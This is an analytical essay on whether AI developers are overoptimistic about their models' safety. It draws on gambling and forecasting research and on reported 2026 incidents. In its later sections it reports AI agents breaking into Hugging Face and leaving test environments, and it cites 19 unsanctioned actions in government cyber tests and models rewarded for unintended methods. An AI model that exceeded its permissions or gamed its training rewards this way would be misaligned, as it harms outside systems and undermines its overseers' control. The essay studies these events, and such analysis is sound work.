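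A comparable study of AI developers would ask the heads of release at ten companies how likely outsiders were to find a serious flaw in their model within six months, compared with the other nine models. If outsiders found such a flaw in only one of the ten, nine of the heads could correctly have answered "less likely than average". A better study would ask each head for a percentage and then count the models in which outsiders found serious flaws. If the answers averaged 5% and outsiders found serious flaws in four of the ten models, the group was too optimistic. *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members* calls this absolute optimism, a personal estimate that is too favorable by an objective standard. Claims that AI developers are too optimistic are usually about absolute optimism, since critics rarely ask whether a company thought itself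 safer than its rivals.

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) studied people who expected to succeed more often than the odds justified. In one experiment, Langer sold office workers $1 lottery tickets, each a card with a picture of a football player. Some chose their card, and she gave the others theirs. Before the draw, she asked what they would sell their tickets for. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others $1.96, according to *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021). In another experiment, some people learned their three lottery numbers over several days and others all at once. Langer then offered to swap their tickets for ones in a lottery with better odds. Of those who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

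The effect of choice has not held up well. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked a number from 1 to 6 or received a random one, then decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Klusowski and colleagues suggest that Langer's office workers may simply have liked the player they picked, or feared the regret of selling a winning ticket. In some of the later experiments, people thought the option they had chosen was more likely to win, but they had believed this before choosing. Clark and Wohl accept much of this, but still think choice is one of several things that can strengthen people's belief that a game involves more than chance.

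These experiments tested choice, so they don't show whether longer involvement, as in Langer's second experiment, makes people overconfident. Involvement is the better comparison for AI engineers, who may spend months building a safeguard. To test whether this makes them overrate it, a company could randomly assign engineers to work on one of two safeguards, then show everyone the same data on both and ask them to estimate how often attacks would get through each. If the people who built a safeguard estimated 2%, those who worked on the other one estimated 8%, and the true rate was 9%, the builders would have overrated their own work.

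The comparison with a lottery is limited, though, because engineers influence how their models behave. Clark and Wohl make a similar point about poker. Players may overrate their skill, but skill does matter, so their sense of control isn't entirely an illusion. A developer's confidence in a safeguard is unrealistic only when it goes beyond what the evidence supports.

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) discuss organizations more directly, but they draw on existing research rather than new measurements. They argue that decision makers treat each problem as unique. Planners forecast by imagining how their own plan will unfold, which the paper calls the inside view, and they neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo also argue that treating problems as unique makes people too cautious when they choose, because they don't consider how risks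 average out over many decisions.

For an AI company, similar projects would be its earlier releases. If outsiders found a serious flaw within six months in 12 of the last 15, the starting estimate that they will find one in the next release is roughly 80%. A team that forecasts 10% because this model had better training may be right, but it needs a good reason. To test Kahneman and Lovallo's argument on AI developers, researchers would need the release plans from many launches, including their forecasts, and a record of whether the planners had looked at earlier launches.

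One correct forecast wouldn't be enough. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes a very accurate forecast that a colleague made by comparing their team with others. He calls its accuracy a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence for the method. An employee's correct prediction of disaster before one AI release deserves similar caution.

### Fifty outside discoveries

Suppose an investigator classifies 50 flaws that outsiders discovered in one developer's models. She finds that 20 were unanticipated, 10 were known to the developer, and 20 are undetermined on the available evidence. For simplicity, assume that with complete records every undetermined case would prove either unanticipated or known.

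The number of unanticipated flaws is between 20 and 40. It is 20 if the developer knew about all 20 undetermined flaws, and 40 if it knew about none of them.

Suppose the developer had forecast that 30 of the next 50 outside discoveries would be flaws it hadn't anticipated. A true count of 38 would suggest that it had been too optimistic about its own foresight, and a count of 22 would suggest that it had been too pessimistic. Both counts are possible, so the sample can't yet show that the developer was too optimistic.

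If the undetermined cases divide like the settled ones, with two unanticipated for each known, the total would be about 33. But companies have good reason to publish evidence that a flaw surprised them and tend to withhold evidence that they knew about it, so the undetermined cases could include a larger share of known flaws. Lawsuits and leaks have the opposite effect, since they mostly reveal records of what a company knew.

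Complete records might not settle the matter either, because the number of surprises depends partly on luck. A forecast of 30 surprises in 50 discoveries gives each discovery a 60% chance of being a surprise. If that forecast was right and the cases are independent, there would still be 31 or more surprises about 45% of the time, but 37 or more only about 3% of the time. So about 17 of the 20 undetermined cases would have to turn out to be unanticipated before the investigator had strong evidence of optimism.

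A more confident forecast would be easier to refute. If the developer had predicted only 10 surprises, the 20 she has already confirmed would be enough to refute the forecast, since that many would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

### Flaws that never enter the count

Another problem is that her sample leaves out every flaw the developer found and fixed before release. This can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. In this invented comparison, outsiders eventually find every flaw that either company leaves in its models.

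| | Careful company | Hasty company |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws staff found before release | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws they fixed before release | 190 | 100 |
| Known flaws that outsiders later found | 10 | 100 |
| Unanticipated flaws that outsiders later found | 20 | 20 |
| Unanticipated flaws as a share of outside discoveries | 67% | 17% |

Each company had found 200 of its 220 flaws in advance, so they foresaw problems equally well. But outsiders see only the flaws that reached the public. The careful company had not foreseen two-thirds of its public flaws, while the hasty company seems to have foreseen nearly all of its own.

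Honest disclosure has the same effect, because anything the developer describes in its system card before outsiders publish it drops out of the count. If the hasty company had disclosed 90 of its 100 known flaws at launch, only 10 would remain in the sample, and its share of surprises would rise from 17% to 67%.

The number of unanticipated flaws avoids this distortion, since it is 20 for each company throughout. But it depends on how hard people look. A chatbot with 500 million users will have more of its flaws exposed than an equally flawed one with 50,000. The count also leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet. The developer probably didn't anticipate many of these, so its foresight may look better than it was. To correct for the flaws a developer fixed before release, an investigator would need a dated list of the flaws its staff found before then, including the ones they repaired.

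### What developers predicted about their own models

Some developers have written down expectations that outsiders can compare with what happened. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into practice systems, and that the newer GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. According to a summary of Axios' *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, OpenAI expected this trend to continue and was preparing as though each new model could reach a "high" level of hacking ability under its own safety rules. Fouad Matin singled out the models' ability to work for long periods as the reason some attacks were possible.

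This was a reasonably good prediction. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it is hard to argue that the company expected its models to be poor hackers. An earlier OpenAI warning about biological weapons also held up, since the company later rated ChatGPT Agent "high" for risk. But OpenAI made that rating itself, so it isn't an independent check on the warning.

Neither statement is easy to score. "Could reach" gives no probability, and preparing for something doesn't mean expecting it. If OpenAI had written that there was a 70% chance of a "high" model by June 2026, outsiders could have grouped that with other 70% forecasts and checked whether about 70% of them came true. The statement also covers only what models could do, not whether they would break into another company's systems without being told to, or whether OpenAI would notice.

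Anthropic's risk ratings are closer to predictions about safety. In 2026 the company raised two of them, for biological weapons and for alignment, from "very low" to "low". Two increases are weak evidence of optimism, because if the ratings were as likely to be too high as too low, two revisions would both go upward one time in four. The increase for alignment may also reflect new information about newer models rather than a mistake in the earlier rating.

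METR criticized Anthropic's February 2026 report for not adequately supporting one of its claims of very low risk, which comes close to an accusation of unrealistic optimism. The criticism doesn't prove that the risk was higher. But it is better evidence about optimism than a judgment made after an accident, because METR based it on the argument and evidence Anthropic had, which makes it much less vulnerable to hindsight bias.

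### Rival readings of the 2026 incidents

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI blamed its 2026 incidents on insufficient security controls combined with models that advanced faster than it had expected. Asianet Newsable was paraphrasing Axios, so the exact wording may not be OpenAI's. The admission about security deserves more weight because it is more embarrassing, whereas customers and investors may even be pleased to hear that a company's models are improving faster than expected.

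Independent evidence supports rapid progress. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity firm Abundant Security, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that AI had become powerful enough within the past six months to automate hacking. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). One company's negligence doesn't fully explain why companies with different managers and security teams ran into the same trouble within months. Rapid progress could be the common cause, but so could competition or industry-wide bad habits.

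Saxe's remark supports the claim that models advanced quickly, but OpenAI's explanation was that they advanced faster than the company had expected. OpenAI's warning after GPT-5 makes that harder to accept, at least for hacking ability. OpenAI may still have been surprised by how its models used that ability. Its earlier models had usually stopped when they hit a restriction, so staff could have forecast the test scores correctly without expecting agents to leave the test.

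Axios also quotes an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face breach had started a broader shift in thinking about safety at AI companies. People who had expected such a breach would have had less to rethink, so this is some evidence that the companies were surprised. But a single anonymous source is weak evidence, and companies also change their plans when regulators start asking questions.

OpenAI's technical report gives a possible cause besides speed. In one training run, models sometimes received rewards after using methods their trainers hadn't intended, and OpenAI found that this may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the breach, Axios reported in August. If so, OpenAI had accidentally helped teach its models to misbehave, and anyone who noticed this in the training records before July would have had an early sign of the problem.

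Critics put more weight on commercial motives. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) responded to the New York Times story about the two employees' emails, writing that a "greedy company" had made a bad choice. He compared the case to the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker was accused of leaving a dangerous fuel tank unrepaired to save money. The executives' reply about release dates is evidence of commercial pressure.

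The reply about deadlines doesn't show how much danger the executives thought they were accepting. An executive who believes there is a 30% chance of a serious incident and goes ahead is gambling with other people's safety. One who thinks the chance is 0.1% may give the same reply because she sees no reason to wait. Marcus's account fits the first executive, while the second may be unrealistically optimistic. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how likely the executives thought an incident was when they replied.

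Others emphasize that security hasn't kept up with rapid progress. According to CTech, AI safety researchers argue that companies are getting better at building autonomous hacking agents faster than they are learning to control them. The Times, in a passage Marcus quotes, reported that employees and independent researchers saw a pattern at OpenAI of not prioritizing security that extended beyond model testing. If OpenAI neglected security in areas unrelated to its newest models, the speed of their progress can't fully explain the neglect.

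These explanations overlap, but they predict different records.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models advanced faster than OpenAI expected | Internal forecasts from before the tests that fall well short of what the models did, and controls that would have held the models it expected | Forecasts that match what happened, or older models that get past the same controls |
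| Decision makers took a known risk for commercial reasons | A message in which someone estimates a serious risk and chooses the release date anyway | Private estimates that the risk was tiny, or similar shortcuts in projects without a deadline |
| Security was weak | Old, ordinary gaps in controls, and warnings about them that predate the newest models | An outside audit from the time that found the controls sound |

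OpenAI could run one of these tests by putting a model from a year earlier into an isolated copy of the July test environment. If the old model also got past the controls, unexpectedly fast progress would be a poor explanation for the breach. If only the newest models did, OpenAI's account would be more believable, but the company would still need a forecast from the time to show that progress was faster than it expected.

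The strongest public evidence is of weak security, which OpenAI has admitted and employees had warned about. This evidence doesn't establish whether anyone was too optimistic. Any executives who thought the controls were good enough despite the warnings were probably too optimistic, but any who knew the controls were poor and went ahead to meet a deadline may have understood the risk well.
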